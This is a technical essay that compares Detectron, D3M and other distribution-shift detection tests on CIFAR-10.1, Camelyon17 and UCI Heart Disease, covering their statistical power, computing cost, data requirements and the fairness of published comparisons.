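Even if theory can't guarantee the link, experiments might show that it usually holds. The most direct evidence comes from the ensembles that Ginsberg and colleagues trained to contradict f on images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. After adding each member, they measured f's accuracy on the images that no member had contradicted yet. This accuracy rose on both datasets as the ensemble grew. Removing images at random would have left it unchanged on average, so the ensembles must have contradicted f more often where it was wrong.

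Ginsberg also plotted f's accuracy on the remaining images against the share removed, and the lines were nearly straight. Their slope gives a rough estimate of how often f is wrong on the removed images. On CIFAR-10.1, f starts at 77% accuracy. If the line reaches 100% by the time every image is removed, removing the first 1% raises accuracy on the rest by at least 0.23 points. This requires f to be wrong on at least 46% of the removed images, twice its average error rate. The early members of the ensemble find many of the mistakes, and later members find fewer.

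Most of the predictions that an ensemble contradicts are still correct. A sample of 50 images from CIFAR-10.1 contains about 12 that f gets wrong. In a typical run, an ensemble of five contradicted f on about 28 images, so f was right on at least 16 of them.

From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, the typical disagreement rate rose from about 38% to 56%, while the error rate rose from 13% to 23%. Neither the disagreement rate nor its increase is an estimate of the error rate. Ginsberg and colleagues claim only that disagreement correlates well with the share of misclassified images.

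The link probably arises because images near the boundary between two classes are both easy for a new classifier to contradict and easy for f to get wrong. The confidence of f tends to be low on the same images, so setting aside its least confident predictions would also raise accuracy on the rest. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training new classifiers reveals mistakes that f's own probabilities would miss. It also covers only one mild shift, between two collections of similar photographs. In the interval example, by contrast, the target lies entirely outside the source, and the model class alone determines how much disagreement is possible.

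## Do disagreement tests need fewer samples than ordinary two-sample tests?

Ordinary two-sample tests detect most shifts given enough samples, but an operator who wants an early warning has only a few new inputs. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore compared Detectron with six other methods on samples of 10, 20 and 50 inputs from three real shifts, and with a seventh method on one of those shifts. The results date from 2023 and cover competing methods published up to 2022.

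### How the rival tests work

**Black box shift detection** compares the model's outputs on old and new data rather than the inputs. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) give the example of a model that predicts pneumonia for 0.1% of patients for several months and then for 5% in January. Since the model is the same, the change must come from the patients. They developed the method for label shift, where some classes become more common but each class looks the same as before. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser and colleagues applied it to other shifts too. They ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the predicted probability of each class and divided the significance level by the number of classes. The 2023 comparison uses this version.

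**Relative Mahalanobis distance** measures how far an input lies from the known classes. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, start from the list of numbers z that a neural network computes for an input just before its last layer. They fit a normal distribution to these lists for each class k, with mean μ_k and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share, and another with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀ to the training data as a whole. The score is the smallest value, over all classes, of

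(z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k) − (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀).

The subtraction cancels features that vary in the same way in every class. Ren and colleagues used the score to flag single inputs. Ginsberg and colleagues tested a whole sample by comparing the scores of old and new inputs with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

**Deep ensembles** are several copies of the same network, trained on the source data with different random seeds. The copies tend to agree on familiar inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones. The 2023 comparison uses five networks for images and ten for heart disease. One version of the test counts the inputs on which the networks do not all agree, and another compares the entropy of their average prediction. Unlike CDCs, the networks are not trained on the new inputs or trained to disagree.

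**The classifier two-sample test** turns the domain classifier of Ben-David and colleagues into a hypothesis test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe five steps:

1. Label the old inputs 0 and the new inputs 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a classifier to predict the labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out set.
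5. Compare that accuracy with guessing. If P = Q, the number of correct answers behaves like the number of heads in fair coin tosses.

**Deep kernel MMD** (maximum mean discrepancy) rests on a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two inputs are. Its statistic estimates

MMD² = average k within the source + average k within the target − 2 × average k between them,

which is 0 if the two distributions are the same. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, train a neural network to define the similarity. They maximize the ratio of MMD² to the standard deviation of its estimate, because this ratio largely determines the power in big samples. Training uses one part of the data. On the other part, the test computes MMD² and checks whether it is unusually large compared with the values it takes when the inputs are shuffled at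 random between the two groups.

Liu and colleagues show that the classifier test is essentially a special case of a kernel test, with a kernel that depends only on the classifier's yes-or-no answers. The classifier test learns its whole rule for telling the two sets apart from the training half, while a deep kernel test learns only how to represent the inputs and still uses the held-out half to help make the final comparison. When they compared 200 real handwritten digits with 200 computer-generated ones, the deep kernel test had a power of 0.56 and the classifier test 0.19.

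*Comparing Distributions by Measuring Differences that Affect Decision Making* (Zhao, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) introduced **H-divergence**, which measures how much worse the best single decision does on a mixture of two distributions than on each alone. Suppose the task is to guess a number, the loss is squared error, every source value is 0 and every target value is 2. The best guess for each set has a loss of 0, but the best guess for an equal mixture is 1, with a loss of 1. In the 2023 comparison, the task is to compress inputs and reconstruct them with a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network. The statistic is the loss on the mixture minus the smaller of the losses on the two sets.

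**Projection norm** (Yu et al., 2022) is a method for predicting a model's error on unlabeled data. It labels this data with the deployed model's predictions, trains another network on those labels, and measures how far the new network's parameters are from those of a network trained on source data. A large distance predicts a high error rate.

### Three shifts that reduce performance

CIFAR-10.1, which lowers accuracy from 87% to 77%, is the subtlest of the three shifts. Liu and colleagues report that the researchers who collected CIFAR-10.1 tried a form of classifier test and found no significant difference from CIFAR-10.

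Camelyon17 consists of microscope images of lymph-node tissue, each 96 pixels wide. The classifier decides whether the central 32 × 32 pixels contain a metastasis. The source images come from three hospitals, and the target images come from a fourth, whose equipment produces visibly higher contrast. The classifier's accuracy falls from 93% on the source images to 81% on the target images.

On the third dataset, the patient records in UCI Heart Disease, a small neural network's AUC drops from 0.85 in the source hospitals to 0.42 in the target hospitals. The AUC of boosted trees drops less, from 0.88 to 0.70.

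For each dataset and sample size, Ginsberg and colleagues drew 100 random sets from the target and recorded how often each test raised an alarm at the 5% significance level. The table gives this rate, the test's power, for samples of 10, 20 and 50 inputs, in that order, with standard errors of at most 0.05.

| Test | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | UCI Heart Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box shift detection | 0.07, 0.05, 0.12 | 0.16, 0.38, 0.87 | 0.13, 0.22, 0.46 |
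| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.05, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.16, 0.40, 0.89 | 0.11, 0.36, 0.66 |
| Deep ensemble, disagreement | 0.23, 0.40, 0.74 | 0.10, 0.11, 0.13 | 0.02, 0.00, 0.32 |
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 0.33, 0.52, 0.68 | 0.14, 0.26, 0.82 | 0.13, 0.32, 0.64 |
| Classifier two-sample test | 0.03, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.11, 0.59, 0.59 | 0.15, 0.51, 0.98 |
| Deep kernel MMD | 0.24, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.42, 0.62, 0.69 | 0.09, 0.12, 0.27 |
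| H-divergence | 0.02, 0.05, 0.04 | 0.03, 0.07, 0.23 | 0.15, 0.26, 0.37 |
| Projection norm | 0.11, 0.17, 0.39 | not tested | not tested |
| Detectron, disagreement | 0.37, 0.54, 0.83 | 0.97, 1.00, 0.96 | 0.24, 0.57, 0.82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 0.35, 0.56, 0.92 | 0.97, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.45, 0.88, 1.00 |

The advantage is largest on Camelyon17. With ten images, both versions of Detectron detected the shift to the new hospital 97% of the time, compared with 42% for the next-best method, deep kernel MMD. Several other methods needed 50 images to pass 80%.

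On the heart-disease records, the entropy version reached a power of 0.88 with 20 patients, compared with 0.51 for the best competing method. This advantage disappeared as the sample grew. With 50 patients, power was 1.00 for the entropy version, 0.98 for the classifier test and 0.82 for the disagreement version. In a comparison with more closely spaced sample sizes, the classifier test matched Detectron at about 40 patients, while deep ensembles, black box shift detection and relative Mahalanobis distance matched it at about 100.

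With 10 or 20 images from CIFAR-10.1, deep ensembles did almost as well as Detectron, and differences of a few points are within the margin of error. Detectron was clearly ahead of deep ensembles only with 50 images. All the other methods were much weaker at that size. Ginsberg and colleagues also ran projection norm on larger samples, and its power was 0.48 with 100 images, 0.76 with 200 and 0.99 with 500. The entropy version of Detectron therefore detected the shift more often with 50 images than projection norm did with 200.

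Liu and colleagues had tested deep kernel MMD on the same pair of datasets, using 1,000 images from each dataset for training and 1,031 for testing. Its power was 0.74, compared with 0.45 for the standard classifier test. Detectron had higher power than both with about a fortieth as many new images. But it used a network trained on the labels of the whole CIFAR-10 training set, while the other two tests used only about 2,000 source images and no labels.

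### What a split costs the classifier test

Detectron has three advantages over the classifier test: it doesn't split the new inputs, it starts from a trained model, and it uses the source labels. The effect of splitting is the easiest to calculate. Suppose the operator has ten new inputs, trains the domain classifier on five and tests it on the other five. The probability of getting all five right by guessing is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3.1%, which is the smallest possible one-sided p-value. A single mistake raises it to 6/32, or 19%, so the test can detect a shift at the 5% level only if the classifier gets all five right.

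The appendix to the Detectron paper describes a two-sided binomial test. With five held-out points, its smallest p-value is 6.25%, so it could never detect a shift at the 5% level. The classifier test detected some shifts with ten inputs, so the experiment must have used a calibrated cutoff, a one-sided test or more than five held-out points. An operator can add old inputs to the held-out set, and with five old and five new inputs the smallest one-sided p-value is 1/1,024. But the classifier would still have only five new inputs to learn from.

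Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the power. If the classifier's accuracy is ½ + ε on m held-out points, the power at the 5% level is about

Φ((ε√m − 0.82) / √(¼ − ε²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A larger held-out set increases m, but it leaves less data for training and so tends to reduce ε. The next table compares the formula with an exact calculation for a one-sided test and a classifier that is right 80% of the time.

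| Held-out points | Correct answers needed | True false positive rate | Power by the formula | Exact power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.1% | 35% | 33% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.1% | 62% | 38% |
| 25 | 18 | 2.2% | 95% | 89% |

Increasing the held-out set from five to ten points hardly helps. Eight correct answers out of ten just miss the 5% level, so the test requires nine. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes that split-sample classifier tests are poorly suited to small datasets and lose power because their statistic takes only a few values.

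These figures are also generous, because they are based on a classifier that reaches 80% accuracy however little data it has. On CIFAR-10.1 the classifier evidently learned almost nothing, since the test's power never rose above 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues independently found the same weakness in *Failing Loudly*. Across their simulated shifts of digits and small photographs, the domain classifier detected 11% of shifts with 50 samples and 51% with 1,000. Black box shift detection, which needs no training on the new inputs, detected 47% and 70% at the same sample sizes.

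### What the trained model and the labels add

A domain classifier has to learn from a handful of examples what distinguishes new inputs from old ones. A CDC inherits f's representation of the inputs, so training only has to change its predictions on some of them. The source labels also limit which predictions the CDC can change without losing accuracy, whereas a domain classifier can fit any accidental difference between a few old and new inputs.

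A trained model and labels are not enough by themselves to detect a shift from few samples. Black box shift detection also uses a trained model's outputs and tests every new input, yet its power on CIFAR-10.1 is close to the false positive rate. A rough calculation shows why. With ten classes, each Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has a significance level of 0.5%. To detect a shift with 50 new images and 1,000 old ones, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new probabilities must reach about 25 percentage points for some class. With ten new images, it must exceed 50 points. A shift that lowers the model's accuracy by 10 points need not produce a gap that large for any class.

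The comparison with deep ensembles is the most informative, because the ensembles use the same source labels and also avoid splitting, but don't train on the new inputs. Training on the new inputs made little difference on CIFAR-10.1 with 10 or 20 images. It made a large difference on Camelyon17, where the entropy version of the ensemble had a power of 0.14 with ten images and Detectron had 0.97.

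One plausible reason is that the new hospital's images look alike. A CDC that learns to change its answer on high-contrast images can contradict f on many of them at once, while changing few of its answers on images from the source hospitals. Photographs in CIFAR-10.1 have no obvious common look, so learning to contradict f on one helps less with the others. The classifier test also had more power on Camelyon17 than on CIFAR-10.1 (0.59 versus 0.04 with 20 inputs).

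If this explanation is right, Detectron's result on Camelyon17 depends partly on how recognizable the new images are, and a much simpler test might also have done well. Directly comparing contrast or color could perhaps have identified the new hospital from ten images, but Ginsberg and colleagues did not include such a comparison. Unlike Detectron, that test would require an operator to know in advance which property to measure.

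### Was the comparison fair?

All three shifts reduce performance, so a test that responds to any change in the inputs should raise an alarm on all of them, as should a test that responds only to harmful changes. The experiment therefore measures only sensitivity. A test could do well on it and still raise many alarms on harmless shifts.

On the heart-disease records, Detectron and the classifier test monitored boosted trees, while the other tests monitored the neural network. Ginsberg notes that the two models perform similarly on source data, but they behave very differently on the target. A network that does worse than chance may produce outputs that are easier or harder to distinguish from its source outputs than is the case for the trees. The results therefore do not separate the effect of the test from the effect of the model.

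The classifier test is the only other test that used the same kind of model as Detectron on these records. The entropy version of Detectron has much higher power than the classifier test with 10 and 20 patients. The disagreement version's power is 0.24 against the classifier test's 0.15 with 10 patients and 0.57 against 0.51 with 20, but both differences could be due to chance. With 50 patients, the disagreement version is clearly worse. For tabular data like these, the evidence for greater sensitivity supports the entropy version, which Ginsberg and colleagues also recommend for the highest power.

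Some of the rival tests' results look odd. For example, the power of deep kernel MMD on CIFAR-10.1 falls from 0.24 with ten images to 0.05 with 50, a drop of more than four standard errors, although more data should make a fixed shift easier to detect. Perhaps the test's real false positive rate with ten images was well above 5%, and many of those detections were false alarms. Or settings that work for thousands of images may be unsuitable for so few. Either way, the 0.24 is weak evidence of how well the method works on tiny samples.

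Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had validated deep kernel MMD and H-divergence only on samples of 200 or more. They used the original code for both. After talking to the developers of H-divergence, they also tried training its autoencoders on source data first, but the test's power remained low. They probably gave both methods a reasonable chance, although nobody had tuned them for this setting.

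The heart-disease figures have further weaknesses. The target hospitals have only 323 patients between them, so the 100 samples of 50 overlap heavily, and the standard errors do not measure how much the results would vary with different patients. Detectron's small calibration pool may also have raised both its power and its false positive rate. Ginsberg and colleagues filled in missing values with a statistical procedure, so if some hospitals had more gaps than others, a test could partly be detecting the filled-in values.

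It is also unclear how much of this shift is covariate shift. The dataset's documentation records heart disease in 46% of the Cleveland patients and 36% of the Hungarian ones, but in 93% of the Swiss patients and about 75% of those in Long Beach. The rate doubles from 41% in the source to 82% in the target. This could happen under pure covariate shift if the target patients' features showed that they were at much higher risk. In that case, a model that had learned the true risks would predict an average risk of about 82% for them. A much lower prediction would suggest that patients with the same values of the nine features are more likely to have heart disease in the target hospitals.

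Using the same features, the trees still rank the target patients considerably better than chance (AUC 0.70), so the relation between features and disease is less likely to have reversed than the neural network's result might suggest. At least part of the network's collapse must come from how it extrapolates, but a weaker change in the relation could still account for some of the trees' loss.

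## What does such a test cost, and can retraining be avoided?

Detectron trains new classifiers on every set of new inputs. This takes computing time, and the operator has to keep the source data for as long as the model is in use. D3M avoids both at deployment by sampling alternative predictions from the deployed model instead of training on the new inputs.

### How much training Detectron needs

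Before the first test, Detectron needs 100 calibration runs. Each run trains up to five constrained disagreement classifiers (CDCs), for a total of up to 500 short trainings. Each test then adds up to five more. An operator who tests weekly for a year would train at most 500 + 52 × 5 = 760 classifiers, about two-thirds of them before any new inputs arrive.

The 500 trainings cover only one sample size, because calibration samples must be the same size as the target sample. An operator who wants to test after 10, 20 and 50 patients needs up to 1,500 trainings. The calibration also has to start again whenever the developers update f.

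The length of each training run depends on the dataset. The table gives upper limits under the settings Ginsberg and colleagues used. Its last three columns are multiples of the work it took to train f.

| Dataset | Training f | One CDC | 100 calibration runs | One test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 epochs | 0.05 | 25 | 0.25 |
| Camelyon17 | 5 epochs | 0.33 | 165 | 1.7 |
| UCI Heart Disease, boosted trees | under 5 seconds | about 1 | about 500 | about 5 |

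A CDC trains for at most ten epochs, and on Camelyon17 each epoch covers only 50,000 of the 302,436 training images. But training f took only five epochs there, so a single test can require more computation than training f did. A test requires less computation when a CDC reaches the limit on lost accuracy early, or when the ensemble has disagreed with f on every input before the fifth CDC is trained.

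For boosted trees, 500 trainings take less than 42 minutes in total. Computing time is therefore no obstacle for small tables of patient records.

Much shorter training may be enough for large networks. In the batch-by-batch experiment on samples of 100 photographs, ten batches, or about a tenth of an epoch, separated CIFAR-10.1 from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. At that length, 100 calibration runs take about ten epochs, which is 5% of the work of training f. Under the full settings, they take up to 25 times the work of training f.

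This saving is less certain for smaller samples. The full procedure already had an AUC of 0.98 with 50 images, so 100 images are an easy case. The experiment doesn't show whether ten batches are enough for 10 or 20 images, where Detectron misses many shifts even with longer training. Training for 50 batches, where the gap in disagreement was widest, would increase the computation for calibration to about a quarter of that for training f, which most developers could still manage.

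### How the other tests compare

Ginsberg and colleagues say Detectron needs more computation than black box shift detection and relative Mahalanobis distance, but a similar amount to deep ensembles, deep kernel MMD and H-divergence. H-divergence is the most similar of these, as it also trains new models in every calibration run. Deep ensembles need several full training runs, but all before deployment.

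| Test | Training before deployment | Training for each test | Source data needed for each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box shift detection | none beyond f | none | stored outputs of f |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | none beyond f | none | stored scores |
| Deep ensemble | 5 to 10 networks | none | stored outputs |
| Classifier two-sample test | none beyond f | 1 domain classifier | inputs |
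| Deep kernel MMD | none | 1 network | inputs |
| H-divergence | 300 autoencoders | 3 autoencoders | inputs |
| Detectron | up to 500 CDCs | up to 5 CDCs | inputs and labels |

By Ginsberg and colleagues' account, projection norm costs at least as much as Detectron.

The last column of the table may matter more than the training. Suppose a company trains a model on records from three hospitals and sells it to a fourth. To run Detectron, the fourth hospital would need the other three's labeled records, or would have to send its own patients' records to the company. Privacy rules may forbid both. With black box shift detection, the company could send the hospital a list of the model's earlier outputs, which contains no patient records.

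Ginsberg and colleagues argue that the extra computation is justified where mistakes have serious consequences, as in health care, criminal justice and education. This answers the objection about computing time well, but it doesn't help an operator who has no right to hold the data.

### How D3M works

The network that D3M monitors has two parts. A feature extractor turns each input into a list of numbers, and a last layer turns the list into a score for each class. D3M uses a *variational Bayesian last layer*, which gives a separate normal distribution for each score instead of the single number an ordinary network gives. A wider distribution means the score is more uncertain.

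Nguyen and colleagues train both parts together on labeled source data. Let z be a set of scores drawn from these distributions, and let softmax(z) be the probabilities that the scores imply. For an input with correct label y, training maximizes

average of log softmax(z)_y over draws of z − KL(distribution of z, prior).

The first term rewards a high probability for the correct label. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes the score distribution according to how far it is from a fixed starting point, the prior. The deployed model f predicts the class with the highest average probability over many draws.

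Calibration then takes place on held-out source data:

1. Draw as many inputs, with replacement, as the target sample will contain, and record f's prediction for each.
2. For each input, draw one set of scores and divide them by a number τ, called the temperature. Convert the results to probabilities, and pick a class at random according to those probabilities.
3. Compute the share of inputs whose randomly picked class differs from f's prediction.
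4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 5,000 such shares, and keep the largest. This is the maximum disagreement rate.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until there are 1,000 maximum disagreement rates.
6. For a test at the 10% level, take the 90th percentile of these rates as the threshold.

At deployment, the operator computes one maximum disagreement rate for the new inputs, and D3M raises an alarm if that rate reaches the threshold. Computing the rate requires only forward passes, which run inputs through the network without changing its weights, followed by random draws. The operator needs the network and the 1,000 calibration values (or just the threshold), but no source data.

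A higher temperature makes the picks more random. Suppose there are two classes and f's class scores 2 points higher than the other. D3M picks f's class 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, 73% at 2, and 55% at 10. When Nguyen and colleagues raised the temperature from 2 to 10 on the photographs, the detection rate fell from nearly 100% to 34%. They recommend values between 1 and 5.

### What D3M saves

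Nguyen and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations that each method needs for samples of 100 inputs. To estimate the operations needed for one test, the last two columns of the table show their calibration figures divided by the number of runs, which was 1,000 for D3M and 100 for Detectron.

| Dataset | Training f | D3M calibration | Detectron calibration | One D3M test | One Detectron test |
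|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Heart Disease (billions) | 0.15 to 0.23 | 9.0 | 18.7 | 0.009 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 (trillions) | 1,560 | 130 | over 1,950 | 0.13 | over 19.5 |
| Camelyon17 (trillions) | 12,020 | 740 | over 11,040 | 0.74 | over 110 |

On images, calibrating D3M takes about a fifteenth as much work as calibrating Detectron, and running a single test takes less than a hundredth as much. Both methods also need to train f, and when that is included, D3M takes about half as much work overall.

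The figures for Detectron are lower bounds and assume very short training. In D3M's settings for CIFAR-10, f was trained for ten epochs. Detectron's calibration takes 1.25 times as much work, so its 100 runs total about 12.5 epochs, whereas the 2023 settings allow up to 5,000. The comparison therefore uses a version of Detectron about as fast as the one with ten batches per run, and the saving in computation over the full version could be far larger.

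D3M could use even less compute. All 1,000 calibration samples come from the same held-out inputs, so the operator could run each input through the network once and reuse the resulting score distributions.

The reported run times are hard to reconcile. Nguyen and colleagues report that all the work before deployment takes less than 5 minutes on the heart disease data and less than 10 minutes on the photographs. In another experiment, they report about one second per calibration value on the heart disease data and two minutes on the photographs. At those rates, 1,000 values would take about 17 minutes and 33 hours, respectively, so at least some of these figures must come from a different setup.

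### What D3M requires instead

D3M works only if the deployed model has a Bayesian last layer, so it can't monitor boosted trees, for example. The developers of an existing network would have to train a new last layer on labeled source data and redeploy the network. Models with a Bayesian last layer were slightly less accurate than those with an ordinary one on heart disease (76% versus 77%) and the photographs (70% versus 72%), and equally accurate on the lymph-node images (94%). Nguyen and colleagues note that the feature extractor can be a language or vision model, but D3M does not work for models that classify by responding to a prompt.

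Finding good settings is the larger burden. Nguyen and colleagues found D3M sensitive to choices such as the temperature, the prior and the network size, and they ran a separate search for each sample size. They acknowledge that this moves work from deployment to the period before it, but argue that the trade is worthwhile for hospitals and small devices with little computing power.

Their count of operations leaves out the search for good settings, which could easily cancel the saving. If each setting requires training f again, trying three settings on the photographs takes 3 × 1,690 = 5,070 trillion operations, while Detectron takes at least 3,510 trillion in total. Changing only the temperature takes much less computation, because f has to be recalibrated but not retrained. Detectron also has settings to tune, such as the training budget.

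### Does D3M sample classifiers?

In their conference slides, Nguyen and colleagues define the maximum disagreement rate as the highest rate at which any model can disagree with f on a sample while agreeing with f on the training data. They describe calculating it by sampling classifiers and keeping the one that disagrees most, which differs from the six-step procedure above.

An ordinary classifier applies the same rule to every input, so it gives identical inputs the same prediction. D3M draws the scores separately for each input and then picks each class separately, so its sampled predictions for identical inputs can differ. Suppose two patients have identical records and f predicts survival for both, but each random pick has a 10% chance of being death. D3M will then predict death for one patient and survival for the other in 18% of the sampled prediction sets.

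Since the draws are independent, each input x matters only through its flip probability, the chance that a random pick contradicts f:

p(x) = 1 − average of softmax(z/τ) for f's class, over draws of z.

The number of contradictions in one sampled prediction set is then like the number of heads in tosses of differently weighted coins. If each of 50 inputs has a flip probability of 10%, a set contains five contradictions on average. The largest number in 5,000 sets is typically 14:

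| Largest number of contradictions in 5,000 sets | Probability |
|---|---|
| 13 or fewer | 24% |
| 14 | 45% |
| 15 | 23% |
| 16 or more | 8% |

The maximum disagreement rate is therefore about 28%, but 18 points of this come from choosing the luckiest of 5,000 sets. Luck contributes less as samples grow. With 200 inputs and the same flip probability, the largest number of disagreements is about 37, or 18%. This is another reason the source and target samples must be the same size.

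The statistic is the average flip probability plus roughly four standard deviations of chance variation. The average flip probability measures how unsure f is. At a temperature of 1, it equals one minus the average probability that the network assigns to f's predictions, so an operator could compute it without any random picks.

This can still be a useful signal of errors. If the network's probabilities are accurate, it misclassifies 10% of the inputs for which it gives its predicted class a probability of 90%, and the average flip probability at a temperature of 1 equals f's expected error rate. But those probabilities may become inaccurate after a shift, and D3M has no independent check on them.

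#### Evidence from D3M's own experiments

Two experiments by Nguyen and colleagues support this reading. In one, they replaced the random choice of class with the highest-scoring class in each draw. The largest disagreement rate over 10,000 draws was only about 5% on both source and shifted data, so the test could hardly distinguish them. With the random choice, the rates were 30% to 50% on source data and often 5 to 10 points higher on shifted data. Most of the useful signal therefore comes from the probabilities, and little from different draws of the last layer.

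In the other experiment, they tested whether the most contradictory prediction set is accurate on the source data. They sampled predictions for the labeled training data along with each calibration sample, found the set with the most contradictions on the calibration sample, and measured its accuracy on the training data. Its accuracy was 65% on heart disease, compared with 76% for f, and 55% on the photographs, compared with 70% for f. These sets therefore fail the accuracy condition in the definition of D-PDD, the kind of deterioration that D3M is meant to detect.

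This experiment is less informative than it looks because the draws are independent. The picks for the training data are unrelated to those for the calibration sample, so the most contradictory set is no better or worse on the training data than any other set. The reported standard deviation on the photographs was 0.00, as expected from averaging tens of thousands of independent picks.

Nguyen and colleagues compare D3M to a scale that is wrong by the same amount on both sides. The comparison holds for false alarms, because unshifted samples and calibration samples go through the same procedure. But D3M may still miss shifts that a search over accurate classifiers would find. Their detection theorems apply only to the ideal version, which searches only accurate classifiers, and not to the sampled version.

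#### Where uncertainty and learned disagreement differ

Suppose 40 of 50 inputs have a flip probability of 0% and the other ten have 50%. The average is still 10%, but the largest number of contradictions is almost always ten, compared with 14 when every input has a flip probability of 10%. D3M therefore treats doubt spread evenly over all inputs as worse than the same average doubt concentrated in one group.

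A trained classifier could produce the opposite result. If the ten doubtful inputs all come from patients with a body temperature below 35 °C, a CDC can learn one rule that contradicts f on the whole group. It may not find such a rule for 50 unrelated patients whose inputs are only slightly doubtful. D3M can't use what the new inputs have in common, because it treats each one separately.

A network with a probability distribution over all its weights could supply real classifiers, since one draw of the weights determines the answer to every input. Nguyen and colleagues tried such a network, and on heart disease data it took about 17 minutes per calibration value, or almost 12 days for 1,000 values. They report its disagreement rates on source data, but not whether it detects more shifts.

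### D3M's benchmark results

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on the same three shifts that Ginsberg and colleagues used. In each of ten runs, they trained a new network, calibrated the test, and applied it to 100 random samples from the target. The table shows the average detection rate, followed by the standard deviation between runs.

| Inputs in each sample | UCI Heart Disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
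|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 ± 0.19 | 0.40 ± 0.10 | 0.89 ± 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.25 ± 0.28 | 0.45 ± 0.10 | 0.93 ± 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.69 ± 0.33 | 0.74 ± 0.12 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.93 ± 0.10 | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| 200 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

D3M works well on Camelyon17 at every sample size. On the other two datasets, it needs about 100 inputs to detect the shift nine times out of ten.

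The averages hide large differences between runs. A standard deviation of 0.33 around a mean of 0.69 means that some runs with 50 heart patients detected most samples and others missed most of them. An operator has only one trained network and can't tell which kind it is without labeled examples of the shift.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute this spread to the random sampling of predictions. That can't be the main cause on the heart disease data. Each detection rate is an average over 100 samples, so independent random errors would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.05. The rest of the spread must come from factors that are fixed within a run but vary between runs, such as the trained network or the threshold.

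Ties can turn small differences of this kind into large ones. In the example with 50 inputs, the 90th percentile of the largest number of contradictions is 15. D3M raises an alarm at 15 or more, which happens in 31% of unshifted samples. Raising the threshold to 16 would reduce this false positive rate to 8% and could change the detection rate just as sharply. Real samples differ in their average uncertainty, which spreads out the maxima and weakens this effect, but with 10 or 20 inputs the steps between possible rates are even larger.

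### Was the comparison with Detectron fair?

Nguyen and colleagues compare D3M with seven other tests and conclude that it performs about as well as the best of them. Several features of the comparison make this conclusion doubtful.

The table appears to reuse the 2023 measurements of Ginsberg and colleagues for the other tests. All seven of those rows match the earlier results to the second decimal, including the margins of error. Nguyen and colleagues describe running H-divergence with a simple density estimate, but its row matches the 2023 H-divergence figures, which came from autoencoders.

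Those measurements used a significance level of 5%, while D3M's used 10%. A higher level makes any test more sensitive. The next table shows estimated results for Detectron's disagreement version at the 10% level, for samples of 10, 20 and 50 inputs. The estimates assume that the test statistic follows a normal distribution with the same spread before and after the shift.

| | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | UCI Heart Disease |
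|---|---|---|---|
| D3M, measured at 10% | 0.40, 0.45, 0.74 | 0.89, 0.93, 0.99 | 0.38, 0.25, 0.69 |
| Detectron, measured at 5% | 0.37, 0.54, 0.83 | 0.97, 1.00, 0.96 | 0.24, 0.57, 0.82 |
| Detectron, converted to 10% | 0.51, 0.68, 0.91 | 0.99, 1.00, 0.98 | 0.37, 0.71, 0.90 |

At 5%, Detectron appears slightly worse than D3M with ten photographs and clearly worse with ten heart patients. After the conversion, it does better than D3M on the photographs and equally well on heart disease. With 20 or 50 inputs from either dataset, it does much better than D3M with or without the conversion.

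The comparison also omits Detectron's entropy version, which detected shift on heart disease more often than D3M did at all three sizes, even at the stricter level.

D3M had another advantage because, for each sample size, Nguyen and colleagues looked for settings with few false alarms on source data and a high detection rate on the known shift. An operator waiting for an unknown shift can check the false alarms but can't maximize the detection rate. The published results are therefore closer to the best D3M can do on these shifts than to what an operator should expect on a new one.

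Nguyen and colleagues averaged only runs with a measured false alarm rate below 10%, which worked against D3M by excluding runs that detected many shifts only because they raised too many alarms. The true false alarm rate of the remaining runs may be somewhat below 10%, in which case the conversion overstates Detectron's lead. But the averages apply only to operators who make the same check and discard a network that fails it, and the paper doesn't report how many runs failed.

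The margins of error aren't comparable either. D3M's margins measure how much the result changes from one trained network to another, while those for the other tests reflect only the limited number of target samples. Detectron's results might also have varied considerably if Ginsberg and colleagues had trained f ten times, so the published margins don't show that D3M is less stable.

The deployed models differ too. On CIFAR-10.1, the network monitored by D3M dropped 13 points in accuracy from 70%, while the one monitored by Detectron dropped 10 points from 87%. On Camelyon17, D3M's network lost 5 points of accuracy and Detectron's lost 12, so D3M's high detection rate there may be more impressive than it looks. A fair comparison would apply both tests to the same network at the same significance level, with settings chosen on source data alone.

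Among the older tests, the entropy version of deep ensembles is probably the most similar to D3M, since it also measures uncertainty without training on the new inputs. On CIFAR-10.1, the ensemble's detection rates at the 5% level were close to D3M's at the 10% level. D3M needs only one network instead of the ensemble's five.

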